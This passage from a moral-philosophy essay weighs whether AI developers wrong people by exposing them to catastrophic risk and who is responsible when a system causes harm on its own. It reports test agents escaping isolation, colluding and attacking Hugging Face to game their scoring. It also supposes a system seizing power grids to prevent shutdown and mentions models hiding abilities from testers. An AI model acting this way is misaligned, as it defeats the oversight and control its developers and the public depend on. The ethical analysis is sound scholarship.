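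People can be right that a wrong matters and still be bad at putting a price on it, so these results do not prove that the underlying judgment is mistaken. But anyone who cites public attitudes to support giving extra weight to preventing human-caused deaths also has to explain why students gave less to victims of war. One answer is that those students often had no good evidence that the victims were to blame, whereas the seal survey's respondents knew that people were doing the drilling. That is a good reason to trust outrage more than victim-blaming, but it does not show that outrage justifies letting additional people die of disease.

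Governments have a further reason to consider these attitudes because they spend the public's money. American regulators value the lives that a rule would save by how much people are willing to pay for their own safety. If each of 100,000 people would pay $60 to reduce their risk of death by one in 100,000, the group would pay $6 million to prevent one expected death. Robinson and colleagues recommend a figure of $6.5 million and suggest that terrorism might justify doubling it. A security rule that costs $10 million for each life it saves would pass a cost-benefit test only with the doubled figure of $13 million.

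This method assumes that individuals are the best judges of their own welfare. It gives some support to spending more to prevent deaths that people especially dread, since dread is itself unpleasant. It gives less support to paying more to prevent wrongful deaths among strangers, since that preference reflects what people think is right more than their own welfare. Spash points out that such valuations have excluded non-consequentialist reasoning. Some people refuse on principle to trade what they value for money, so a survey of what people would pay can understate their objection to a wrong as easily as exaggerate it.

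The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, says that governments should take account of special concern about a risk if it comes from people's values, but not if it comes from "factual mistakes". By that standard, an official could give extra weight to AI deaths because the public objects to companies gambling with lives, but not because the public overestimates the odds. The surveys so far don't show which of these explains the public's concern. A private donor has even less reason than an official to defer to public attitudes, because donors spend their own money and don't have to represent anyone else's preferences.

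## Is exposing people to AI risk a wrong before anyone is harmed?

No AI system has killed people on the scale that Christiano and Hubinger fear, and perhaps none ever will. So if AI developers are already wronging people, it must be by exposing them to danger. Whether exposure alone can be a wrong affects what a donor should fund, because some work makes dangerous projects safer and other work stops them.

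Suppose a man plays Russian roulette on a friend while she sleeps. The gun doesn't fire, and she never learns what he did. Judith Jarvis Thomson called this a pure risk, meaning a risk that never leads to the harm in question. Nearly everyone agrees that he acted wrongly, but philosophers disagree about why. On the harm-based account, he should not have pulled the trigger because it might have killed her. He was reckless, but he did not harm her. On the exposure account, he wronged her by risking her life without adequate justification, whether or not the gun fired.

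Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, lists several signs that the man infringes one of her rights. No amount of pleasure from the game could justify what he does, a third party may use force to stop him, and he could fairly be punished. The harm-based account can explain why someone should stop him, since nobody knows beforehand that she will survive. It less easily explains why, if he confesses in the morning, she can resent what he did to her as well as what it reveals about him.

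The law gives each account some support. Claimants in negligence have to prove actual harm, so they have no remedy for exposure to an unreasonable risk alone. *Negligence Without Harm* (2022) argues that this rule is incoherent because it lets people breach a legal duty without legal consequence. But courts can refuse compensation and still regard the exposure as wrong. Lewinsohn (2024), in *‘I didn’t know it was you’*, discusses a 1928 opinion in which the American judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that driving at reckless speed through a crowded street wrongs other travellers whatever the consequences.

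### Is a risk itself a harm?

A defender of the exposure account can say that the risk itself harmed the sleeping woman. Finkelstein (2003) argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so anyone who imposes one leaves them worse off. We would all prefer not to face a chance of being shot, and on this view, frustrating that preference is bad for us even if we never find out.

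Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, replies that we normally want to avoid risks only because we want to avoid the harms they may cause. He compares this to a man who wants snow in the mountains so that he can ski. If it snows but he never skis, the snow does him no good. Likewise, frustrating the woman's wish to avoid the risk does not make her worse off if the gun never fires.

Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, asks when the harm would occur. In one of his cases, Beth builds a machine that spins 20 lottery balls and fires a gun at Adam, who knows nothing about it, if it draws number 13. The machine poses no risk until Beth starts it, and once it draws a ball, the outcome is settled. The risk could therefore harm Adam only while the balls are spinning. But suppose that someone looking after Adam's interests learns from a perfect predictor that number 13 won't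 come up. That person would pay nothing to remove the risk, so Rowe concludes that the risk itself does Adam no harm.

Someone might answer that nobody can predict the draw in real life. Rowe thinks this makes the risk a fact about what people know, and Beth's uncertainty cannot by itself damage Adam's interests. If she fires a revolver that she believes contains one bullet but actually contains a blank, the chance of killing him exists only in her mind.

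Rowe's argument is convincing, but it only slightly weakens the exposure account, because he accepts that imposing a risk can wrong someone. He thinks the wrong is smaller if the risk is not itself a harm. A police officer who walks through an empty house without permission also violates a right without harming anyone.

Some risks cause harm before any disaster happens. Maheshwari (2021) argues that the harm-based explanation of why pure risks are wrong is plausible only where the risk harms the people who bear it, for example by distressing them. Someone who lies awake worrying about AI has been harmed in this way. But a donor can count it like any other harm, and that distress gives no reason to think developers have wronged people who have never heard of the danger.

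### Lost options, domination and disrespect

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk on people can wrong them without ever injuring them, because it can set back their autonomy. He compares it to laying a trap on a path. Even if nobody steps in the trap, it takes away the option of walking there safely, and people need an adequate range of safe options to direct their own lives.

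Kenneth Simons, who reviewed Oberdiek's book for the law site Jotwell in 2018, offers a counterexample to Oberdiek's view. A surgeon accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient, and it could cause fatal bleeding at any time, whatever the patient does. Bowen adds that playing Russian roulette on a baby is plainly wrong, even though a baby has no autonomy to lose. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would be more like the sponge than the trap, because nobody could avoid it by choosing another path. Oberdiek could reply that such a risk makes every option unsafe. But then the risk seems wrong simply because people might die, and their range of options no longer explains much about why it is wrong.

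Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, look instead at the relationship between people who impose a risk and people who bear it. In 2018 residents of Chandler, Arizona, protested against Google's trials of self-driving taxis, one of which had nearly hit a 10-year-old boy. The boy's father said he did not want to be the cars' "real-world mistake", and his mother complained that nobody had asked if they wanted to take part. Companies had moved their trials to Arizona from states with stricter safety rules, and residents had no say.

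On Maheshwari and Nyholm's account, a company dominates people when it can put them in danger at will and with impunity. Such cases involve unequal power, a dependence that people cannot easily escape, and a lack of control by those who bear the risk. Maheshwari and Nyholm compare the residents of Chandler to a slave with a kind master. The master never interferes, but the slave is still unfree because the master could change his mind. Frontier AI fits this account of domination well. Chandler's residents could at least move to another town, but nobody can move out of reach of a system that might kill everyone.

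The account is less clear about why ordinary recklessness is wrong. Maheshwari and Nyholm say that a drunk driver dominates the other drivers on the road, even though any of them could endanger him in the same way. If domination doesn't require unequal power, calling the driver dominating adds little to the complaint that he risked other people's lives. The account is most convincing when one side has lasting control over the other's safety, as an AI company may.

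A simpler explanation is disrespect, which Lazar also used to explain why an injury is more than a harm. *Risky Killing* (Lazar, 2017) describes a demolition worker who blows up a building for a minor commercial benefit and kills a man trapped inside. If she thought there was a 1% chance that someone was there, her choice implies that she valued the benefit at least a hundredth as much as avoiding an innocent person's death. If she thought the chance was 80%, it implies that she valued the benefit at least four fifths as much, which is far more disrespectful. Lazar also thinks she makes the man less secure, because she leaves his survival to luck.

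Lazar writes about risks that kill someone, but his reasons for not imposing them apply before anyone dies. They also apply to the sleeping woman, the baby and, if the surgeon was careless, the patient with the sponge. Disrespect is therefore a better basis for the exposure account than lost options, and it doesn't require a risk to be a harm.

### Why not forbid driving?

If exposing people to any risk violated their rights, we could hardly do anything without wronging someone. Driving to work puts pedestrians at risk, and in Smith's example, making toast carries a tiny risk of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

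Forbidding only risks above a certain size, such as one in 500,000, does not solve the problem. Suppose the man playing roulette picks one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers at random, and only one of them contains a bullet. The chance of killing his friend is one in 600,000, which is below the limit, but it would still be wrong for him to play.

A limit on the risk to each person also gives odd results when many people are in danger. In an example from David McCarthy, a man can dump a toxic chemical either in a pond he shares with one neighbour or in a river with a million people living downstream. Using the pond exposes the neighbour to a one in 1,000 risk of harm, while using the river exposes each person downstream to a one in a million risk. If the limit is one in 500,000, only dumping in the pond infringes anyone's rights. But if the risks are independent, dumping in the river has about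 a 63% chance of harming at least one person.

McCarthy concludes that every risk infringes a right but that good enough reasons can justify the infringement. On this view, the river case involves a million infringements and the pond case only one. But people make toast for a small pleasure, and if that is enough to justify infringing a right, the right offers little protection. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, argues that both the size limit and the idea of justified infringements face serious practical problems. He thinks that without an adequate account of where the limit lies, the problem of paralysis seems fatal to a right against risk.

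Smith distinguishes how probable a harm is from how normal it would be. Roughly, a harm is normal if it needs no special explanation, as when a loaded revolver fires, but not when a toaster kills the neighbour. Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. This matters by Smith's standard because, if a company launched a superintelligence without such a plan and lost control of it, few people would think the disaster needed a special explanation.

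None of these difficulties helps a developer who imposes a 1% risk of death on everyone. That is 5,000 times the limit of one in 500,000, and no one thinks drivers may impose a risk anywhere near that high on each pedestrian they pass. The comparison with ordinary risks helps the developer only if the risk from AI is tiny. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, says he would not object to an AI model with a one in 10³⁰ chance of ending civilisation, since he probably runs a greater risk of starting a global catastrophe whenever he crosses a street. But he puts the current risk in double-digit percentages and thinks developers must show that it is small before they release a model.

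### Could anything justify the risk?

Large risks can be permissible if the people who bear them agree. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks a family whether he should jump a drawbridge that has started to open. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The family can refuse, but Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has sought consent from few if any of the eight billion people his company may be endangering.

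Developers have at least talked about the danger in public, whereas Maheshwari and Nyholm describe contractors in San Francisco who sent janitors to clean Amazon offices without telling them that people with Covid-19 had been there. But warning people about a risk doesn't amount to asking their permission to impose it, just as a driver who shouts that his brakes are faulty has not obtained pedestrians' permission to keep going.

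The many millions of people who use AI products may have tacitly consented to the risks of those products, but this doesn't show that they accept the development of a far more dangerous system, and they can't accept it on behalf of a neighbour who uses no AI. Refusing to use the products wouldn't protect them from that system either. Simons recalls John Locke's example of a man who wakes up in a locked room and enjoys the conversation so much that he never tries to leave. He stays willingly even though he isn't free to go. Enthusiasts for AI are in a similar position, because they would face the same danger if they objected.

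Requiring consent from every individual is too strict for a project that affects the whole world, because it would give each person a veto. Häggström accepts that such a rule would have stopped much of the technological progress that made people richer. He asks instead for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In August 2025 he judged that neither condition was met.

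Government permission is not enough to prevent domination. Arizona permitted the taxi trials, but the decision-makers had not consulted residents, and Maheshwari and Nyholm think the companies still dominated the residents. If the US government approved a dangerous AI system, it would answer to fewer than one in 20 of the people at risk. Its approval could still make the decision to launch less arbitrary, particularly if the government had the power to stop a launch and used that power.

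People may also have to accept some risks because they share in the benefits. Drivers endanger one another, but nearly everyone gains from having roads. Oberdiek extends this argument to Amish farmers, who reject modern transport but still benefit from a general rule that permits activities with similar risks and rewards. AI risk is less reciprocal, since most people impose no comparable danger on the developers. AI's benefits could still be shared widely enough for the argument to apply, if Bostrom is right about how much longer survivors might live. But benefits can make it reasonable to agree to a risk without showing that anyone has agreed. A surgeon wrongs a competent adult by operating without consent, even if the expected benefits outweigh the risks.

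A general rule also has to account for repeated risks. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development, because advanced AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure separately to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

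Taking precautions is the condition a company can most easily meet by its own efforts. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities before release, but Häggström doubts that these tests are adequate. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter, and a sufficiently capable model might hide its abilities from the testers. Testing also requires running the model, which would already be dangerous if the model were good at manipulating the company's staff.

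Taking every known precaution is not enough to justify a launch, because the company could choose not to launch. Similarly, if a mechanic cannot repair a car's brakes, the owner should leave the car in the garage, however hard the mechanic has tried. A developer who believes the best available precautions still leave a 1% risk of killing everyone therefore needs some further justification for launching. Häggström concludes that the leading companies are acting impermissibly. For risks as large as he describes, the lack of consent and the weakness of the tests support his conclusion, but someone who thinks the risk is negligible has little reason to accept it.

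### One per cent of eight billion

Suppose a company is about to launch a system with a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people and no adequate justification for doing so. On the harm-based account, the moral concern is the 80 million expected deaths. On the exposure account, the launch also certainly wrongs all eight billion people, even though there is a 99% chance that none of them dies. Cardozo's opinion supports counting everyone on Earth as wronged, since Lewinsohn reads it as implying that a careless act wrongs everyone in the danger zone, even if each faces a very low risk.

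Being exposed to a risk is much less bad than being killed, so the exposure isn't necessarily worse than the expected deaths just because more people are exposed than are expected to die. To compare the two, a donor needs to know how many exposures matter as much as one death.

We can separate the wrong of exposing people to risk from the harm itself by imagining a case in which nobody will die. Suppose 1,000 people are each about to play Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger. Unlike the players, a bystander knows that none of the guns will fire. She can either stop all the games or save one person from drowning. Surely she should save the drowning person. If so, preventing one exposure matters less to a bystander than a thousandth of a death, even though each player believes there is a one in six chance of killing someone.

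Exposing someone to a 1% risk should be no more disrespectful than exposing them to a higher one, so each exposure should still count for less than a thousandth of a death. Eight billion exposures would then add the equivalent of fewer than eight million deaths, which is under 10% of the 80 million expected deaths. The company would commit an enormous wrong by exposing people to this risk, but that wrong would add only a little to a bystander's reasons for preventing the launch.

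Defenders of the exposure account can accept this limit without calling the wrong trivial. The players may be strictly forbidden to gamble with the strangers' lives even though a bystander has more urgent things to do than stop them, as in Steuwer's case of the twisted arm.

A donor also has to avoid counting the same disrespect twice. If the company disrespects everyone it exposes to risk, that includes the people who would die. A donor who includes this disrespect in the weight of the exposures should not include it again in k, the extra weight of each wrongful death.

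### Halving the risk or ending it

Suppose safety research could halve the danger from this launch, while a successful campaign could halt the project permanently.

| Outcome | Expected deaths | People exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Launch with a 1% risk | 80 million | 8 billion |
| Launch with a 0.5% risk | 40 million | 8 billion |
| Project halted | 0 | 0 |

Halving the risk halves the expected deaths but still leaves everyone exposed. If the company had no right to impose a 1% risk, it probably has no right to impose a 0.5% risk either. Halting the project prevents both the deaths and the exposure, though it gives up any benefits. A pause followed by the same launch would only postpone the exposure.

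Real grants have much smaller effects. Suppose a grant for safety research would cut the risk by a ten-thousandth of its present level, and a grant for a campaign would have a one in 10,000 chance of halting the project. Each would avert 8,000 deaths in expectation, but the campaign would also prevent 800,000 exposures in expectation. If each exposure counts for a thousandth of a death, the limit suggested by the roulette case, preventing them is worth as much as averting another 800 deaths. The donor should therefore prefer the campaign if both grants avert the same number of deaths, but not if the safety research averts 10% more.

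Even this small advantage depends on the wrong staying equally serious as the risk falls. Lazar thinks disrespect grows roughly in proportion to the probability of killing someone. If it grows exactly in proportion, halving the risk also halves the seriousness of the wrong done to each person. Safety research then reduces the wrong by the same proportion as the expected deaths, and the campaign has no advantage over it.

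Safety research could also end the wrong by making the risk small enough to be permissible. If the limit were one in 500,000, a 1% risk would have to be halved 13 times to fall below it. The first halving would avert 40 million expected deaths and the thirteenth fewer than 10,000, so it would be absurd to value the thirteenth more just because it crosses the limit. A donor should therefore treat the seriousness of the exposure as a matter of degree, even if the law needs a fixed limit.

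On the domination account, donors have a reason to support public oversight as well as technical research. Even a safer system leaves people at the company's mercy if the company's managers alone decide whether to launch it, just as the slave still depends on a kind master. Giving an accountable public body the power to stop launches would reduce that dependence even if the risk stayed the same. But if oversight did not make people safer, donors would have to weigh this reason against the lives their money could save elsewhere.

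On the exposure account, a company commits the wrong when it launches a dangerous system, so a bystander must act before the launch to prevent it. Defences against a system that is already running can then prevent only the deaths, though they might also prevent the wrong if the wrong were killing people rather than exposing them to risk. The defences could still save billions of lives, which is a far stronger reason to build them than any extra weight the donor would give to stopping the launch.

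## If an AI system causes a catastrophe on its own, is it the developers' doing?

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a program that can work through a long task without step-by-step instructions. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and the agents escaped a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. Nobody had told them to attack another company. *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (Claims Journal, 2026) presents the break-in as an accident, while *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) presents it as the models' doing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit that November, calls it "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face".

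People could disagree in the same way about an emergent catastrophe, a disaster that an AI system causes by its own behaviour, without its developers intending or ordering it. Suppose a company launches a system to manage businesses. Six months later the system takes over power grids to prevent anyone from shutting it down, and 100 million people die. Some might say that the developers killed these people through a machine, others that the developers created a new agent that did the killing, and others that they recklessly released a danger that later caused the deaths.

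If the system is a machine that the developers used, the developers are the killers. Their wrong isn't complete until people die, so a bystander who disables the system in the fifth month still prevents wrongful killings. If the system is a new agent with moral responsibilities, it does wrong in the sixth month, and the developers may be no guiltier than a murderer's parents. If the system is a danger that the developers released, they do wrong on the day of the launch, and the deaths are consequences of a wrong already committed, as with the poisoned well.

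The descriptions of killing and releasing can both be true. Frick, in *Dilemmas, Luck, and the Two Faces of Morality*, discusses two equally drunk drivers, each with a 2% chance of killing someone. Lara gets home safely, while Ursula kills a child. Frick separates how badly a person has behaved from how seriously that person has wronged others. Lara and Ursula behaved equally badly, but Ursula wronged someone far more seriously, because Lara only exposed people to a risk. On this view, the launch determines how badly the developers have behaved, but how seriously they wrong people depends on what the system does next. A bystander who disables it in the fifth month can still keep the developers from wronging 100 million people in the gravest way, even though the launch was just as reckless.

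### Did the developers kill, or only allow deaths?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, killing requires neither intention nor certainty. A driver who runs someone over without noticing has killed them, and so has a poisoner whose small doses worked despite a 20% chance of failing. So developers may have killed people even if they wanted nobody to die and couldn't be sure that anyone would.

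Philippa Foot distinguishes doing harm from allowing it by how a person is related to the sequence of events that ends in the harm. Someone who starts the sequence, or keeps it going when it would have stopped, does harm. Someone who removes an obstacle to it, or fails to stop it, allows harm. A company that built an AI system and set it running started the sequence, even if it could claim that it only removed an obstacle when it let the system out of the laboratory.

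The philosopher Fiona Woollard asks whether an unbroken series of facts of the right kind connects a person's behaviour to the harm. Roughly, these are facts about what happens, since a fact about what is missing usually counts only as a background condition. In the example, the company trains and runs the system, the system sends commands to the grid, and the power fails. Each step is something that happens, so the developers do harm. A regulator that never inspected the company would allow the harm, because its failure to inspect is a fact about what is missing.

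Frances Kamm's test leads to the same conclusion. When you let someone die, they lose only life they would have had with your help. The people who die when the power fails didn't depend on the developers' help to stay alive, so the developers didn't merely let them die.

On Warren Quinn's account, developers can also do harm after the launch by leaving a system running. Suppose you are taking a train to rescue some drowning people when you see a man tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you don't because you want to reach your destination. Quinn thinks you kill the man even though you do nothing, because the train is acting as your agent. If you had some other reason for not stopping the train, and wouldn't have minded someone else stopping it, you would only let him die. By analogy, a company that sees its system misbehaving and leaves it running for the profits does harm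 at that point, even if the launch had looked safe.

### When something else comes between

These tests need a limit, because almost every act has distant effects. In *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, Unruh (2020) notes that when a driver runs over a pedestrian, the driver's parents also contributed to the harm, as did the doctor who once cured her of an illness. Unruh proposes that a harm falls under the rule against doing harm only if the person could reasonably have foreseen it or it followed directly from what they did. Someone who puts poison in a friend's tea, reasonably believing it is sugar, does harm because the result is direct. A woman whose child grows up to poison somebody does not do harm, because the poisoning was neither reasonably foreseeable nor a direct result of what she did.

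The power failure comes six months and many steps after the launch, so whether it is the developers' doing depends on whether they could have foreseen it. They could hardly have predicted that particular disaster, but Unruh argues that people needn't be able to predict the details. Suppose someone knows that tipping an unknown chemical into a well will eventually create a poisonous residue. They have a reason not to tip it in, even if they don't know when this will happen or what the poison will do. Similarly, developers who know that a system could kill on a huge scale have a reason not to launch it.

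Foreseeability in this broad sense seems to cover too much. A drive to the supermarket slightly delays other people, which can affect who meets whom and therefore who is born, and some of those born as a result may commit murder. A driver can know this in general terms too. Unruh answers that the rule against doing harm gives no reason to avoid an act that doesn't raise anyone's risk, given what people know beforehand. As far as the driver can tell, staying at home is just as likely to lead to a murderer's birth. Launching a dangerous AI system does raise people's risk of dying, unless Bostrom is right that it would save them from even greater dangers.

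Another person's choice can also break the link between an act and a harm. If a shopkeeper sells a kitchen knife and the customer murders someone with it, the customer did the killing, not the shopkeeper. Woollard and the philosopher Jonathan Bennett both hold that some harms that come about through other people's voluntary acts don't count as one's own doing. But Unruh thinks that someone who orders another person to tip the chemical into the well can still count as doing harm. So a decision by the system isn't enough to clear the developers of responsibility.

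Suppose a tiger escapes from a private zoo and kills a child. The tiger picked its victim, but it can't understand that killing is wrong, so its choice doesn't relieve the keeper of responsibility. If the keeper knew the fence was rotten, he did wrong before the tiger got out. If the fence was sound and an earthquake brought it down, the death was an accident, unless nobody should keep tigers near a town at all. An AI system may be harder to contain than a tiger, because it can search for flaws in its containment that its developers have missed.

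A leak from a laboratory is similar, except that a virus makes no choices. Scientists can have a good reason to handle a dangerous virus, such as developing a vaccine, just as OpenAI had a good reason to find out how well its models could hack. That purpose may justify the work, but it doesn't excuse poor containment. Scientists who make a virus more infectious also bear more responsibility than those who store a natural sample, because they, like AI developers, have created a new danger.

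The comparison with a hired adult is the most favourable to developers. If a company hires a security guard after careful checks and he assaults a visitor, the guard is to blame. If the company knew that he had assaulted people before, it shares the blame. But developers shape a system's behaviour through training, while an employer doesn't form a guard's character. The guard can also understand why the assault was wrong and answer for it, and it is doubtful that any AI system can. If a future system could, its developers would be more like parents who knew before the birth that their child had a one in ten chance of killing everyone, and the fact that the child made its own decisions would not excuse them.

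### Could nobody be responsible?

Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow argue that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", in which no person is responsible for what a machine does. Matthias holds that people are responsible for a machine only to the extent that they can predict and control it. A learning system changes with experience in ways that its makers did not program and may not understand, so he concludes that they lack the control that responsibility requires.

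Sparrow makes a similar argument about autonomous weapons. Suppose one commits an atrocity. It seems unfair to blame the programmers if they couldn't have predicted it, or the officer who deployed the weapon if the officer couldn't control which targets it chose. Blaming the weapon makes little sense, because nobody can punish it. If the same is true of an AI catastrophe, millions could die without there being a wrongdoer, just as there is none in Mogensen's case of the machine that pushes the hiker.

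The argument concerns what the system does after its release, but the developers still control whether to release it. If they know they can't predict its behaviour, they have a reason not to release it, and its unpredictability is a poor excuse if they do. A man who sets off a homemade rocket in a crowded square can't predict where it will land, which is why he shouldn't set it off. He is reckless if he knows the danger and ignores it, and negligent if he doesn't realise the danger but should. Sparrow himself used the gap to argue against deploying autonomous weapons, because he thought somebody must be answerable for deaths in war.

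A smaller responsibility gap remains where developers take every reasonable care and have a good justification for launching, but the system still fails in a way nobody could have foreseen. The blame anyone deserves may also fall short of the scale of the disaster, since no act of negligence seems bad enough to match a billion deaths. But for a bystander, who isn't trying to find someone to punish, it is enough that the deaths would result from a decision that wronged the victims.

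### Developers who think their system is safe

An argument from the debate about AI safety would clear many developers of wrongdoing. In deontology, whether an act is wrong often depends on what the person intends and believes. So, the argument goes, someone breaks a rule against risking enormous harm only if they believe their work is likely to cause it. If the actual danger were enough to break the rule, the rule would be consequentialist. On this view, critics who think a developer has misjudged the risk should argue about the risk, instead of accusing the developer of breaking a rule that applies only to people who share the critics' beliefs.

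This is right about developers who have good grounds for thinking their system is safe. They aren't gambling with people's lives as the man playing Russian roulette is. But a rule can depend on what the evidence supports, which may differ from both the actual danger and what the developer believes. Such a rule isn't consequentialist, because it can forbid a launch even when the benefits would outweigh the danger.

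A sincere belief can also be a person's own fault. In an example from the philosopher W. K. Clifford, a shipowner talks himself out of his doubts about whether his old ship is seaworthy. He sends it to sea full of emigrants, sincerely believing that it is safe, and collects the insurance money when it sinks. Clifford held him guilty of their deaths because he had no right to believe the ship was safe on the evidence he had. Philosophers call this culpable ignorance. AI companies face a similar temptation, since they can make a great deal of money by deciding that a system is safe. If a company skips a test because it fears the result, not knowing the result doesn't excuse it.

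If only beliefs counted, a company that studied the danger and took it seriously could be breaking the rule, while a rival that launched an equally dangerous system without studying it would not be. Companies would then have a reason to avoid learning how dangerous their systems are.

Many developers can't use this defence anyway, because they can't say they were unaware of the risk. Hubinger and his employer, Anthropic, have publicly acknowledged the danger. The California Attorney General quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see "a meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". These people need to justify taking the risk. The defence is more plausible for a developer who has studied the arguments carefully and, like Marcus, remains unconvinced that AI could wipe out humanity.

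### What could OpenAI have foreseen?

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour at Hugging Face. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had tasks that OpenAI didn't realise were impossible. The agents' main motive for the attack seems to have been to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

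These findings fit parts of each description. No one at OpenAI wanted the attack, and the agents organised it themselves. But the agents were trying to pass a test OpenAI had set, in an environment it had built. An employer who unknowingly gave its staff impossible targets, and then failed to notice hundreds of them planning a burglary, would also bear some responsibility.

California alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight. According to the complaint, the company deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it experiments with its models. In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than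 80 times during testing. California is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

In Newsday's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson responded that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

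OpenAI's own technical report supports part of the state's case. According to the summary in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. That looks reckless if staff saw the signs and carried on, or negligent if they overlooked signs they should have noticed. The outside investigation can't settle which it was because the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside its scope, as Greenblatt (2026) explains in a summary published under the same title.

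The company's reply may be a fair complaint about being singled out, but it is a weak defence against the charge that the problem was foreseeable. If every laboratory has identified the problem, every laboratory has reason to expect it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. One of the investigators still calls the incident "absolutely wild" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. But a failure can take a surprising form even when people had good reason to expect some failure, as with the unknown chemical in the well.

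The incident also makes it harder for developers to call a similar failure unforeseeable. The first zookeeper whose tiger climbs a certain kind of fence may have an excuse, but the next one to use that fence does not.

### How much of the risk is wrongful?

The expected deaths from AI fall roughly into three groups. Deaths are wrongful if they result from a launch that developers knew, or should have known, was too dangerous to be justified. They are excusable if the launch was too dangerous but the developers had good grounds for thinking otherwise. They are accident-like if a justified launch goes wrong despite proper care. Deaths from deliberate misuse, as when a terrorist uses an AI model to make a weapon, are wrongful whatever the developers did.

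Let s be the share of expected AI deaths that are wrongful. If only those deaths get the extra weight k, the average AI death has a weight of 1 + sk. Suppose 60 of every 100 expected deaths are wrongful, 30 are excusable and 10 are accident-like. Then s is 0.6, and if k is 0.1, the average weight is 1.06.

Whether excusable deaths should also count depends on where the extra weight comes from. If it comes from disrespect, as on Lazar's account, these deaths should be left out, because a reasonable mistake shows no disrespect. But Frick treats excuses as part of judging the person who acts, so one could hold that an excused developer still gravely wrongs the people who die. On that view, s would rise to 0.9 in this example, but the average weight only to 1.09.

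Even a reckless launch may carry some risk that isn't wrongful. If a sober driver has a one in a million chance of killing a pedestrian and a drunk driver has a ten in a million chance, only nine tenths of the drunk driver's risk is due to drinking. Now suppose a company launches a system with a 1% risk of catastrophe when proper precautions would have cut this to 0.1%. If launching at 0.1% would have been justified, a tenth of the risk is accident-like and s is 0.9. If launching would have been unjustified even at 0.1%, the whole risk is wrongful and s is 1.

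Someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate should set s high, because the leading developers know about the danger and a risk that large is hard to justify without humanity's consent. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny has reason to set s lower, because a tiny risk is easier to justify and a developer who overlooks it is easier to excuse. That person should expect work on AI to avert fewer deaths, and should also think that fewer of those deaths would be wrongful.

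## Does it matter that someone else would build it anyway?

A developer can admit that a launch is dangerous, and that any deaths would be the company's doing, and still deny that launching is wrong. If this company held back, the developer may say, a rival would build the same thing. This is the replaceability argument. Unlike the claim that AI's benefits outweigh its dangers, it doesn't need the launch to do any good:

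1. If this company doesn't build the system, another company will build an equally dangerous one at about the same time.
2. So building it leaves nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been.
3. An act that leaves nobody worse off isn't wrong.
4. So the company does nothing wrong by building it.

Companies tend to use only parts of this argument. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to "adjust our requirements" for safety if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Marcus replied that OpenAI was in effect admitting that nothing it says about safety is "carved in stone". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that by September 2026 executives and researchers increasingly saw "a race they can't safely slow on their own".

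Some developers go further and claim that their company makes things better because it is more careful than whoever would replace it. That claim needs evidence about how the rival would behave, whereas the argument above requires only that the rival be no safer.

### Does one company make no difference?

In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) imagines a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but points out, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he refuses. Glover observes that a hired killer or a supervisor at Bergen-Belsen could give the same excuse, since somebody will always take the job.

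Glover defends consequentialism, so he looks for effects that the scientist has overlooked instead of calling the work forbidden in itself. In one of his examples, 100 armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that when harm comes in degrees, each person is responsible for a fraction of it, however small. Elections are different, because a vote that doesn't change who wins has no direct effect on the result.

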